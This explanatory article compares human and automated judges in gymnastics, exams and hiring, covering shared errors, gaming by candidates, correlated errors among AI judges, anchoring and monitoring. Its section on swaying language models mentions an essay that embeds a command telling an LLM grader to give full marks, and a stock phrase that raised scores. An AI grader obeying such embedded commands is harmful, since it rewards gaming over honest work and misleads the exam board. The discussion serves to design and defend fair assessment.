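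A shared judge also stops some bad candidates from passing by luck, because independent boards give every candidate, good or bad, more chances to pass. Suppose each board wrongly passes one bad candidate in ten. If their errors are independent, a bad candidate who tries all three boards has a 27% chance of passing at least one. If the boards share a judge and the candidate submits the same work to each, the chance stays at 10%.

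Which error matters more depends on the qualification. A shared judge might be the safer choice for a licence to fly passengers, because passing incompetent people does so much harm. It is much harder to justify for a language certificate that people need to get work, where it leaves 100 good candidates in every 1,000 with no way to pass.

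## How people adapt their work to a single judge

Athletes, exam candidates and job applicants find out what judges reward and prepare accordingly. In the floor competition, the retrained machine scores a tumbling routine 0.3 higher than an equally good lyrical one, so a gymnast who switches to tumbling gains that much at every event. If one judge out of five had the same preference, switching would add only 0.06, and only when that judge was on the panel. A coach might therefore redesign a routine for the machine, but would be unlikely to do so for the panel.

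A single judge's preferences are also easier to discover. Until the judge is updated, every score it has given is evidence of how it will score future work. Scores from last year's panel are much weaker evidence of how this year's panel will score if the members have changed.

### Real improvement and gaming

Preparing for a judge isn't necessarily a problem, since teachers hope that exams will make students study harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018; journal version 2020) models the choice between effort that improves the work and gaming, which improves only the score. In the model, people divide a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees the resulting marks but not the activities.

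Their example is a class with a test and homework. An hour of study adds 2 marks to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 marks to the homework alone. Suppose a student has ten hours, and each hour adds as much as the last:

| How the student spends ten hours | Test | Homework | Grade if only the test counts | Grade if each counts for half |
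|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cheating on the test | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Five hours cheating, five copying | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Cheating is the best way to raise either mark, but studying improves both at once, so it gives the best grade when they count equally. In this example, studying is still the best choice if the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade.

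No weights will help if gaming is too easy. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, a student who divided the time equally between them would get 25 on both, compared with 20 from studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general test is whether a student could gain dishonestly, in less than an hour, what an hour of study adds. At 3 marks an hour, this takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. At 5 marks an hour, it takes only 48 minutes, so no grading formula that rewards higher marks can make studying the best choice. They also proved that if any such formula can make studying the best choice, a weighted sum can too.

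Catering to one judge's quirk gains less when the work is scored by a panel whose members have different quirks. Suppose an hour of real practice adds 2 points to every judge's score, while an hour spent on one judge's quirk adds 3 points to that judge's score alone. If that judge scores alone, catering to the quirk gains more than practice. On a panel of five, it adds only 0.6 points to the mean score, while practice still adds 2. But if all five judges share the quirk, catering to it adds 3 points again, so a panel with similar tastes offers little protection against gaming.

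Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can also game several judges one at a time, which matters when the judges decide separately, as employers do. Suppose five employers each use their own test and hire anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant with ten hours to prepare could practise honestly, score 20 on every test and get no job. The same applicant could instead game one employer's test, score 30 on it and get hired. Having many judges discourages gaming only if someone combines their scores. Hedden and Raghavan therefore suggest merging the algorithms into one that gives each applicant the average score. Employers would then share a single judge, but it would be harder to game.

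### Nonsense essays and older software

Early essay-scoring programs were easy to game because they measured features that usually accompany good writing rather than the quality of the argument. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2002 study by Powers and colleagues in which repeating sentences or whole paragraphs could raise an essay's score.

The best-known demonstration is the BABEL Generator, a program by the retired MIT professor Les Perelman that produces grammatical gibberish. Engadget's *Essay generator can spew out BS, still get you an 'A'* (2014) reported that the program took less than two seconds to write an essay capable of scoring 90% or better. Perelman reports on the project's website, in *BABEL Generator*, that its essays scored consistently high on every scoring platform tested, including ETS's e-rater.

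Candidates can't run the BABEL generator in an exam hall, but Perelman argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that students could put the same features as its output into any essay, however incoherent. The ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor responded with a filter. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) reports that it could flag BABEL essays without adversely affecting a large set of honest ones, but warns that such essays are only one kind of gaming.

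### Attempts to sway language models

A language model is harder to fool with gibberish, but it may have other weaknesses. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that scores short answers about how to handle situations at work or college. A language model looks for signs of skills such as collaboration, and a statistical formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 real answers and had the system score them again.

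| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeated the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Added a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Added a summary of the situation | 3.12 |
| Added a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Introduced errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Rewrote in very simple language | 2.89 |
| Rewrote in more complex language | 3.22 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
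| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Length alone did not raise the score, and repeating the answer lowered it. Not every recent system penalises repetition. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which duplicating the text raised scores by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale.

The stock phrase raised the average score by 0.17. It also reduced the spread of scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained most. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such phrase, but a coaching company could try hundreds and teach the best ones, so deliberate gaming might have a much larger effect. The scores for mismatched answers suggest that rehearsed material could also help somewhat, since a good answer to the wrong question lost only about half as much when it showed the right skill.

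Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only one system, which is meant to ignore writing quality. An essay marker meant to reward good style may score complex language quite differently.

The experiment also tests whether machine-written prose scores higher. GPT-5 mini rewrote the students' answers, and the scoring system used models from the same family. The rewritten answers closest to the originals in reading level averaged 3.08, almost the same as the students' own wording. But the ideas were still the students', and a model that wrote the whole answer might supply better ones. Other scoring models may also give different results, since some language models favour their own answers and others mark them down.

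Hiding instructions in an essay is a more direct attack. According to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a simple, unprotected grading prompt is vulnerable to a forceful command in the essay to give full marks. The prompt can include an instruction to ignore such commands, and a person reading the essay would probably notice them.

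### Coaching for a machine-scored test

Some candidates try to game the automated scoring of Pearson's PTE Academic, an English test used for university admission and visas. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) reports that they most often do this by memorising a script. For the essay, they learn several general sentences with gaps for the topic, such as a promise to discuss arguments on both sides. For a picture-description task, some plan which colours and numbers to mention before seeing the picture.

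Pearson's software had rejected irrelevant answers since the test began in 2009, but memorised scripts improved until both the software and expert human raters had trouble spotting them. In 2022 the company added a system that compares each answer with a collection of known scripts and estimates how much of the answer is memorised. Answers above a set limit received zero. From 2024 Pearson also had people check for gaming.

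Some candidates adapted to criteria the machine may not use. Coaches advised them to imitate a British accent, speak like a robot or talk unnaturally fast. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully understand how a system judges them, perhaps because it is complex or a company keeps it secret. Such people can waste effort adapting to a quirk the system doesn't have. If they all believe the same rumour, their work may become more alike even when the rumour is false.

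### Has work become more alike?

Many people who memorise scripts produce nearly the same text, but automated scoring isn't necessarily the cause. Hughes and Clesham note that the same essay script circulates for many other English tests, and some of those use human examiners. People will use scripts for any predictable task with a valuable result.

The best experimental evidence concerns how people describe themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who thought an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they expected an AI to value analysis. In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected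 an AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have passed under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

Participants also presented themselves as less creative and less willing to take risks when they expected an AI judge, although the researchers treated these results as exploratory. These findings are only indirect evidence of convergence. They show that the average answer shifted, which can happen without people's answers becoming more alike.

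There is little direct evidence. None of these studies compares essays, applications or sports routines from before and after automated scoring was introduced, using similar work that people still judged as a control. A control is needed because other things change at the same time. Applicants now use the same few AI writing tools, which could make their texts more alike even if people read every one. In gymnastics, changes to the value of an element could make routines more alike even if the judging software had no influence.

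An organiser could measure convergence by calculating the chance that two randomly chosen competitors made the same choice. If ten opening tumbling passes are equally popular, the chance that two gymnasts use the same one is 10%. If half the gymnasts switch to one pass and the rest divide equally among the other nine, the chance rises to 28%. For essays, the organiser could calculate the average similarity between pairs of answers to the same question. Either measure needs several years of data, because fashions also change under human judges.

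### Styles that never get a second chance

If an unfamiliar style scores badly the first few times, competitors may abandon it before anyone learns whether those scores were unlucky. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm. They tested it with a simulation of people choosing between two options:

1. Each option has a fixed chance of success, which nobody knows. The computer draws both chances at random, with middling values more likely than extreme ones.
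2. Everyone sees the results of the same few initial trials of each option.
3. People then choose in turn for 1,000 rounds. Each chooses greedily, taking the option with the higher success rate so far and never experimenting.
4. With shared information, everyone sees all earlier results. With separate information, people belong to groups and see only the initial trials and their own group's results.
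5. At the end, an observer combines all the results. The simulation has failed if the better option doesn't have the higher observed success rate.

Sharing information made the observer fail more often to identify the better option, regardless of the number of initial trials. The observer failed less often when there were more separate groups.

Suppose, for example, that a familiar style succeeds 50% of the time and an unfamiliar one 70%, but in three initial trials of each, the familiar style succeeds twice and the unfamiliar one only once. The next person chooses the familiar style, and so does everyone after that unless its observed success rate falls below one-third. That rate will probably settle near 50%, so the unfamiliar style may never get a fourth trial. With several separate groups, one might start with four failures in a row using the familiar style, switch to the unfamiliar one,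 and show the observer how good it is.

Hedden and Raghavan also proved that separate information works better whenever the process runs for long enough. Each group eventually settles on one option, and p is the chance that it settles on the worse one. Groups that share information act as one group, so the chance of failure is p. With k separate groups, the observer fails in the long run only if all of them settle on the worse option, because otherwise at least one group keeps testing the better one. If p is 0.3, five separate groups would reduce the chance of failure from 30% to about 0.2% (0.3⁵).

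That figure is too optimistic because all the groups see the same initial trials. Suppose a quarter of initial trials are so misleading that p is 0.9, while for the rest p is 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but all five groups would now fail about 15% of the time. Separate groups can't easily overcome a misleading start they all share, just as a larger panel can't remove its judges' shared error.

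Hedden and Raghavan doubt that real systems explore as little as this. Large online platforms deliberately show some results they rate lower, and a few people who ignore the recommendations can generate enough information for everyone. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same person, so most have to try someone further down the list. In another simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms that started with separate information still made better hires than firms that started with the same information. But a shared algorithm that combined all the firms' initial information did better than either.

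The simulation fits hiring better than sport or essay marking because it assumes that trying an option shows how good it is, as an employee's work might. When a judge gives an unfamiliar routine a low score, the routine could be poor or the judge could be wrong. A gymnast who keeps trying the style learns only how the judge scores it, so the organiser needs reference scores for unfamiliar work.

### An algorithm that favours uncertain candidates

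An automated judge can also be designed to explore. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) compared two ways of choosing whom to interview, using applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large US company. A standard algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm picked those with the highest optimistic estimate of that chance, which favours people about whom the company knows little.

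Suppose the company has interviewed many people like applicant A and estimates A's chance at 30%, or 35% at best. It has interviewed few people like applicant B, so it estimates B's chance at 25%, but the chance could plausibly be as high as 45%. The standard algorithm picks A, and the exploring one picks B. If several applicants like B then do badly, the range narrows and the next applicant like B loses the advantage.

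| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose people who were much more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, but the standard algorithm more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the standard one's.

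The company didn't use either algorithm, so Li and colleagues had to estimate the results for applicants it had never interviewed from those of similar applicants it had interviewed. They also measured success mainly by whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, which depends on the company's own later judgement. Their more limited data on job performance pointed in the same direction.

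The exploring algorithm is itself a single automated judge, so a single judge can explore. But the method suits choosing whom to interview better than setting final scores. A company can interview someone because it is unsure about them, but a federation can't fairly award a medal for that reason. The federation could instead have experts score unfamiliar routines outside competition and use those scores to retrain the judge.

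### What newcomers gain from published criteria

A judge with known, stable preferences is easier to game but can be fairer to people without connections. Li and colleagues cite research on elite firms in which one recruiter said of an applicant, "She plays squash. Anyone who plays squash I love." An applicant who has never met such recruiters can't know that squash matters, and may never have had the chance to play it.

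Keeping the criteria secret could make this inequality worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrecy favours insiders who know how a system works, and that information tends to leak out through the decisions anyway. Pearson gives every candidate the criteria for each type of question in its *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, including the rule that an essay of fewer than 120 words receives zero. Candidates can also take practice tests scored by the official system, according to Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic*, whereas few people can rehearse in front of the panel that will judge them.

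A common standard can also reduce the advantage of having more time or money to prepare. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that half of all colleges accept only one admissions test and the other half accept only a different one. A student with enough time and money to prepare for both can apply everywhere, while others have to choose. If every college accepts either test, preparing for one is enough.

Clear information about the judge might prevent some of the adaptation that Goergen and colleagues found. When they asked participants to consider how their assumptions about the algorithm could be wrong, the participants presented themselves much as they did to a human assessor. Telling candidates what the judge values should work at least as well, if the description is accurate.

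A panel can publish its criteria too, so these benefits don't require an automated judge. An automated judge has the special advantage of letting candidates practise with the system that will score them, but this also helps coaches find the system's quirks. A coaching company with hundreds of students can test far more phrases than one newcomer can. Organisers that offer such practice should therefore keep looking for tricks that raise scores without improving the work, and correct the judge when they find one.

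## Combining human and automated judges

An organiser can combine human and automated judges in several ways. The automated judge can take measurements while people judge quality, count as one vote on a panel, supply a second score to compare with a person's, or settle challenges to people's decisions. Each arrangement removes some errors but not others.

### The machine measures and people judge quality

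Having a machine measure physical facts while people judge quality suits scores that combine the two, as in gymnastics. This removes the noise in people's measurements but not the errors that judges share about quality. Any bias in the machine's measurements also affects every competitor's score in full, because no second measurement offsets it.

The benefit of automating measurement depends on how much of the total error comes from it. Suppose the two difficulty judges have an error of 0.10 and the execution panel has an error of 0.18. If the errors are unrelated, their squares add, and the error in the total score is √(0.10² + 0.18²) = 0.21. A machine that halved the difficulty error would reduce the total error only to 0.19, and a perfect machine would reduce it to 0.18. An organiser should therefore find out which part of the score is less accurate before paying to improve either.

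The rules also have to assign each fault to either the automated judge or the human judges. Otherwise, a gymnast could lose marks twice for the same bent leg. Hiding the measurements from the people who judge quality helps, since a judge who knows that a leap fell short may also mark down its artistry.

### The machine as one vote

In the floor competition, the mean of five judges has an error of 0.18. The retrained machine scores every tumbling routine 0.15 too high and every lyrical routine 0.15 too low. If the machine's errors are unrelated to the judges' and its score has weight w in the result, the combined error is

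√((1 − w)² × 0.18² + w² × 0.15²)

The table also gives the error in a gymnast's average over ten events, assuming that each event has a new panel and that no shared error persists from one event to the next.

| Machine's weight | Error at one event | Error over ten events | Tumbler's advantage over an equally good lyrical gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | 0.057 | 0 |
| One-sixth | 0.152 | 0.054 | 0.05 |
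| Half | 0.117 | 0.080 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.30 |

A weight of one-sixth makes the machine an equal sixth judge. Adding it improves a single result much more than adding a sixth human judge, which would reduce the error only to 0.173. Giving the machine half the weight is better still for one event, but over a season it is worse than having no machine, because the human judges' errors average out while the machine's bias towards tumbling remains. A machine can therefore have more weight in an exam that people sit once than in a league table.

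These figures are less favourable if the machine was trained on panel scores and reproduces some of the judges' errors. If its errors correlated at 0.5 with those of the panel's mean, the error at half weight would be 0.143 instead of 0.117.

An equal vote also protects against large machine errors if the panel uses a trimmed mean. If a camera fault makes the machine give a good routine 3.0, trimming removes that score. If the machine had half the total weight instead, the 3.0 would greatly lower the final result.

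### Two scores and a third marker

An exam board can have a person and a machine mark each essay separately and call in a third marker when the two marks are far apart. ETS used e-rater as a check of this kind.

Suppose the errors in both marks are unbiased and independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The gap between the marks then has a standard deviation of 0.71 points. If the errors are normally distributed and the board refers every essay with a gap of more than 1 point to a third marker, it refers 16% of essays.

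This arrangement catches errors that only one of the two makes, but not very reliably. If the machine marks one group's stories 0.6 too low, about 30% of those stories go to a third marker. The other 70% receive the average of the two marks, which is 0.3 too low. If the human markers share the machine's bias, the two marks differ no more than usual, so only 16% of the stories go to a third marker and the rest end up 0.6 too low.

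When two equally accurate marks are far apart, one is usually too high and the other too low, so their average still has an error of only 0.35. Replacing both with a third mark that has an error of 0.5 would make the result less accurate, whereas averaging all three would reduce the error to 0.29. Replacement makes sense if the third marker is much more accurate, or if large gaps mostly come from blunders, such as a page that the machine failed to read.

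When human and automated scores differ significantly, the board should investigate both, because the machine may not have caused the gap. *Differences between human and AI scoring*, a meta-analysis of English language tests, recommends this. It found almost no average difference between people and purpose-built scoring systems, but a difference of 1.14 standard deviations between people and large language models. If essay marks had a standard deviation of 1 point, a language model with that average difference would exceed the 1-point limit on 58% of essays. Third markers would then spend most of their time correcting the model's general severity, which the board could have adjusted for beforehand.

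### People decide and the machine settles challenges

A challenge system corrects only the errors that somebody notices and wants to reverse. In baseball's trial, it corrected about two of every nine wrong calls. Each successful challenge also introduces any bias the machine has.

In baseball, every wrong call hurts one team, and that team can challenge it. But exam candidates, like gymnastics coaches, query only scores that seem too low. Suppose 10% of candidates receive a grade that is too low and 10% a grade that is too high. If half of the first group challenge successfully, 5% of grades are still too low and 10% too high. The challenges have removed a quarter of the errors but made grades too high on average.

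A challenge system also favours people who know how to use it. One school may query every doubtful grade while another can't afford the fees. Refunding the fee after a successful challenge helps, much as baseball lets a team keep a challenge that succeeds. But a family that can't risk losing the fee may still not apply. Organisers have to check some unchallenged cases to find the errors nobody reports.

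### Why people should score first

A machine's score can influence the people who are supposed to check it. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes an experiment in which Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos gave graded student work to more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Some teachers believed the grade came from an AI system, and others believed it came from another teacher. Teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it.

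The errors should have been easy to spot. According to PsyPost, the teachers had a checklist of which parts of the answer were right and wrong. The suggested grade was always five out of ten, but the work deserved eight in one version and two in another. Both groups saw a suggested grade, so the comparison measures only the extra influence of the AI label. The full influence of seeing any grade first could be larger.

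Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested whether it matters if people make a judgment before or after seeing AI advice. Trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answers, while another saw the recommendation first. Half the recommendations contained a deliberate error.

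When the recommendation was wrong, the odds of a fully correct final answer were 1.91 times as high in the group that had answered before seeing it (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). For example, if 40% of answers were correct when people saw the recommendation first, 56% would be correct when they answered first. Answering first also lowered the odds of copying the bad recommendation completely by 60%.

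Answering first may be a disadvantage when the advice is good, because people can become attached to their own answer. With correct recommendations, the odds ratio was 0.82, but its interval of 0.60 to 1.13 is compatible with a sizeable loss or a small gain. The experiment supports the general precaution, but because participants chose between teaching plans rather than giving scores, it can't show how many points a marker's score would move.

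Even a moderate influence of the machine's score on the human judges would undo the arrangements above. Suppose each of the five gymnastics judges moves halfway toward the machine's score. The machine officially has one-sixth of the vote, but its real weight becomes 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2, or 58%. If the essay marker also moves halfway, every gap between the two marks halves, which the board would see as excellent agreement. Referrals to the third marker would fall from 16% of essays to about 0.5%, and from 30% to about 2% for the stories that the machine marks 0.6 too low.

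*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests withholding the AI's decision until the end for this reason. In practice, the software should lock a person's score before it reveals the machine's. If the person may then revise their score, the organiser should keep both versions to measure the machine's influence.

Asking someone to approve a machine's mark is a much weaker check. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* reports concern from a university trial that reviewers might only glance at the work and the AI's feedback "before clicking ‘next’". Screen design can make this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2,784-person experiment in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. Changing a mark should therefore take no more work than accepting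 it.

An AI judge should not see earlier scores either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a way to test whether earlier scores influence the judge. The judge scores submissions with no history, with a note that the work is a revision, or with a randomly chosen earlier score that is always below the acceptance threshold. If the judge scores independently of this information, its average scores should be the same in all three conditions.

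### Juries of AI models

People who grade text with a language model have often relied on one large model, such as GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a jury of smaller models from different families instead. Across six datasets, the jury outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias toward its members' own output and cost less than one-seventh as much.

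A jury helps most if its members make different mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if both are accurate overall. A model from Google and one from Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models.

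Choosing models from different companies seems to help only a little. Among the nine models Kohli tested, the error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

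Weighting the votes didn't help much either. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights, the best reliable method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the jury lost through correlated errors. Removing a model sometimes worked better, since six of the nine models lowered the jury's accuracy.

People appear to be more independent than models. Kohli simulated panels of ten by drawing at random from the 100 labels people had given each question, and these panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That implies an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, so nine people would be equivalent to 3.9 to 5.5 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. A real panel whose members had trained together could be less varied than these simulated ones.

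Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared several juries on RewardBench, which covers a range of subjects, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety. Both tests involve choosing the better of two answers. The correlations and effective numbers in the table come from RewardBench.

| Jury | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct, RewardBench | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
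|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding the weak open-weight models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, because strong and weak models rarely made the same mistakes. But the most independent jury wasn't always the most accurate. On RewardBench, the three leading models did better than the full jury of eleven, while on the safety test the full jury did best.

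Some of the 0.56 correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, three judges who give the right answer all appear to make the same error. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge appeared to be wrong 8% of the time, as these do on average, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. An organiser who finds that accurate models share many errors should have people recheck those cases before concluding that the models are wrong.

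Adding more models to a jury soon stops helping. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the share of models that chose each answer with the share of people who did, using three sets of questions that many people had answered. A jury of 32 models came about as close to the human shares as two to four randomly chosen people would have. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would come no closer than four people would.

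They also improved groups of the five or seven most accurate models by replacing at most two models in each. The removed models ranked among the top six for accuracy and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, yet the group's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because the removed models had largely duplicated others.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but you can't tell which one from a vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

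A board that uses an AI jury can send split verdicts to a person, but it should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous ones.

### One algorithm that averages many

Employers and universities make separate decisions, but they could in principle combine their judgements in one algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan tested this idea with a simulation of hiring:

1. There are 1,000 candidates, whose true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.
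2. An estimate of a candidate's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5.
3. In the first system, all firms share one estimate of each candidate. In the second, each firm has its own. In the third, all firms share the average of those separate estimates.
4. The firms hire, either in turn or all at once, and the researchers compare the average true value of the people hired.

The pooled algorithm led to the best hires for every number of firms. Separate algorithms were almost as good, and the ordinary shared algorithm was clearly worse than both. Firms that decide separately each use only their own estimate, although together they have much more information, and pooling uses all of it in every decision.

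The simulation assumes that the firms' errors are independent, which is the best case for pooling. With ten firms, the average estimate has an error of 0.5/√10, or 0.16. The error would rise to 0.26 if the firms' errors had a correlation of 0.2, and to 0.39 if the correlation were 0.56, as it is among the leading AI models. Ten similar algorithms would therefore be only slightly better than one, which has an error of 0.5.

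Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that firms would build such a system. One employer might use a personality test and another might look at candidates' social media. A pooled algorithm would need both for every candidate, and the second source may add too little to justify its cost. If the separate judgements come from hiring managers, every manager would have to assess every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automation. An employer with unusually good information also has a reason to keep it from competitors.

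Competition is a partial remedy. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if all firms rely on the same limited algorithm, one firm can profit by finding good candidates the algorithm overlooks. They cite a theoretical result that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible. This still allows a loss of up to half, though they expect the loss to be much smaller in ordinary cases.

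Unlike these employers, a sports federation or exam board controls all the scores, so it can average several judgements of the same work without persuading competitors to share anything.

### A lottery near the cut-off

An automated judge can turn a tiny difference in scores into a firm decision. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 and two gymnasts' scores differ by 0.02. If the errors are unrelated and nothing else is known about the gymnasts, there is only a 54% chance that the higher scorer is better. Some philosophers and computer scientists would draw lots in such cases.

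Hedden and Raghavan describe an argument for lotteries from the philosopher John Broome. He thinks that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. If their claims are slightly unequal, he thinks each person should still have a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. Jain, Creel and Wilson used this view in 2024 to argue for some randomness when machine learning is used to allocate scarce resources.

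A second argument is that a lottery stops the same error from excluding someone everywhere. Creel proposes that each firm add randomness to its own résumé screening. She argues that people whom a shared algorithm rejects everywhere could reasonably object to it if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just move it to other people.

If three exam boards share an automated judge and a pass mark, a good candidate whom the judge scores just below the mark fails at all three. If each board instead independently gave everyone close to the mark a 50% chance of passing, this candidate would have a 12.5% chance of failing at all three. But an unqualified candidate with the same score would have an 87.5% chance of passing at least once.

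Hedden and Raghavan question the argument from fairness. Job candidates differ in merit, and fairness may require that the best one get the job. Even if Broome is right, a lottery can be further from the ideal than choosing one candidate outright. If one candidate ought to have a 90% chance and the other 10%, giving the first the job is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

In practice, gathering more information is also usually better than drawing lots. A board can have several people re-mark the essays near the cut-off and improve the decision for everyone close to it. A lottery is more defensible when further marking can't separate the candidates, or costs more than the decision is worth. Each candidate's chance should then rise gradually with their score, because a lottery within a fixed band of scores only creates a new cut-off at the band's lower edge.

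### Checking the system during use

Testing an automated judge for bias before adoption shows how it behaves under test conditions, which may differ from those in use. The University of Cambridge's *OpRaise Report*, on AI marking in universities, found that accuracy varied substantially between institutions. It recommends that each institution test the exact system on its own assessments and then monitor it continuously.

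The most useful routine check is to have people mark a random sample again without seeing the machine's marks. Reviewing appeals and large gaps between marks is no substitute, because it mostly finds errors that someone has already noticed. But a random sample of 400 essays would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 5% of candidates, too few to detect a modest bias.

The sample therefore has to include extra pieces of work from small groups of candidates and in unusual styles. This comparison doesn't reveal errors that the re-markers share, so the board should also have senior examiners check some of the re-markers' marks.

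Everyone in the same season or exam session should also face the same version of the judge. If a fault forces a change, the organiser should use the corrected version to rescore everyone already judged in that season or session, and to score those still to come. The organiser should also record which version produced each result.

A supplier may change a hosted model without the organiser noticing. Running the same hundred test cases every day would reveal this. A deterministic judge should give exactly the same scores each time. If a judge's scores normally vary between runs, the organiser can look for a shift in their average or spread.

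### Appeals and suspension

A candidate who appeals needs a reason for the mark that someone can check against the work. *The ethics of deploying large language models in high-stakes automarking*, a 2025 article in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's Research Matters, treats the explainability of automated marks as a central ethical issue. A language model can easily write a plausible explanation, but it may not describe what produced the mark. It is safer for a person to identify the passages that justify the mark under the published criteria.

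Sending an appeal back to the same deterministic algorithm would produce the same mark. Using another AI model is not much better. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when the first is wrong, the second will also be wrong about 60% of the time. Appeals should go to a person who hasn't seen the original mark.

Sometimes the appeal also needs new evidence, from a fresh attempt or a different task. Pymetrics reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so even rescoring a bad performance perfectly would have left the applicant with a bad result. *Algorithmic Pluralism* argues that when only one test leads to an opportunity, the test's oversights are magnified, and that people need more than one kind of assessment.

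Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes important qualifications as a social contract. Students in England currently expect trained human examiners to mark their exams, and Ofqual warns that any automation must take account of its effect on public trust. Human review on appeal would partly meet this expectation, but only for students who ask for it.

Some existing laws require parts of this system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can generally demand human intervention and contest the result. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Neither law requires blind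 re-scoring of a random sample, a version freeze during a season or a threshold for suspension.

Before scoring begins, when nobody knows whom a suspension would help, an organiser should set the threshold for suspending the automated judge. The threshold should depend on how large an error would change results. If gymnasts ranked next to each other are usually 0.1 points apart, a confirmed bias of 0.1 points between styles is a good reason to suspend the judge.

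Confirmation matters because repeated checks produce false alarms. If the organiser tests ten groups at the usual 95% level and none has a real bias, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have one. Requiring a fresh sample from the same group to show a significant bias in the same direction reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1%. Some failures, such as a camera that has stopped working, need no confirmation.

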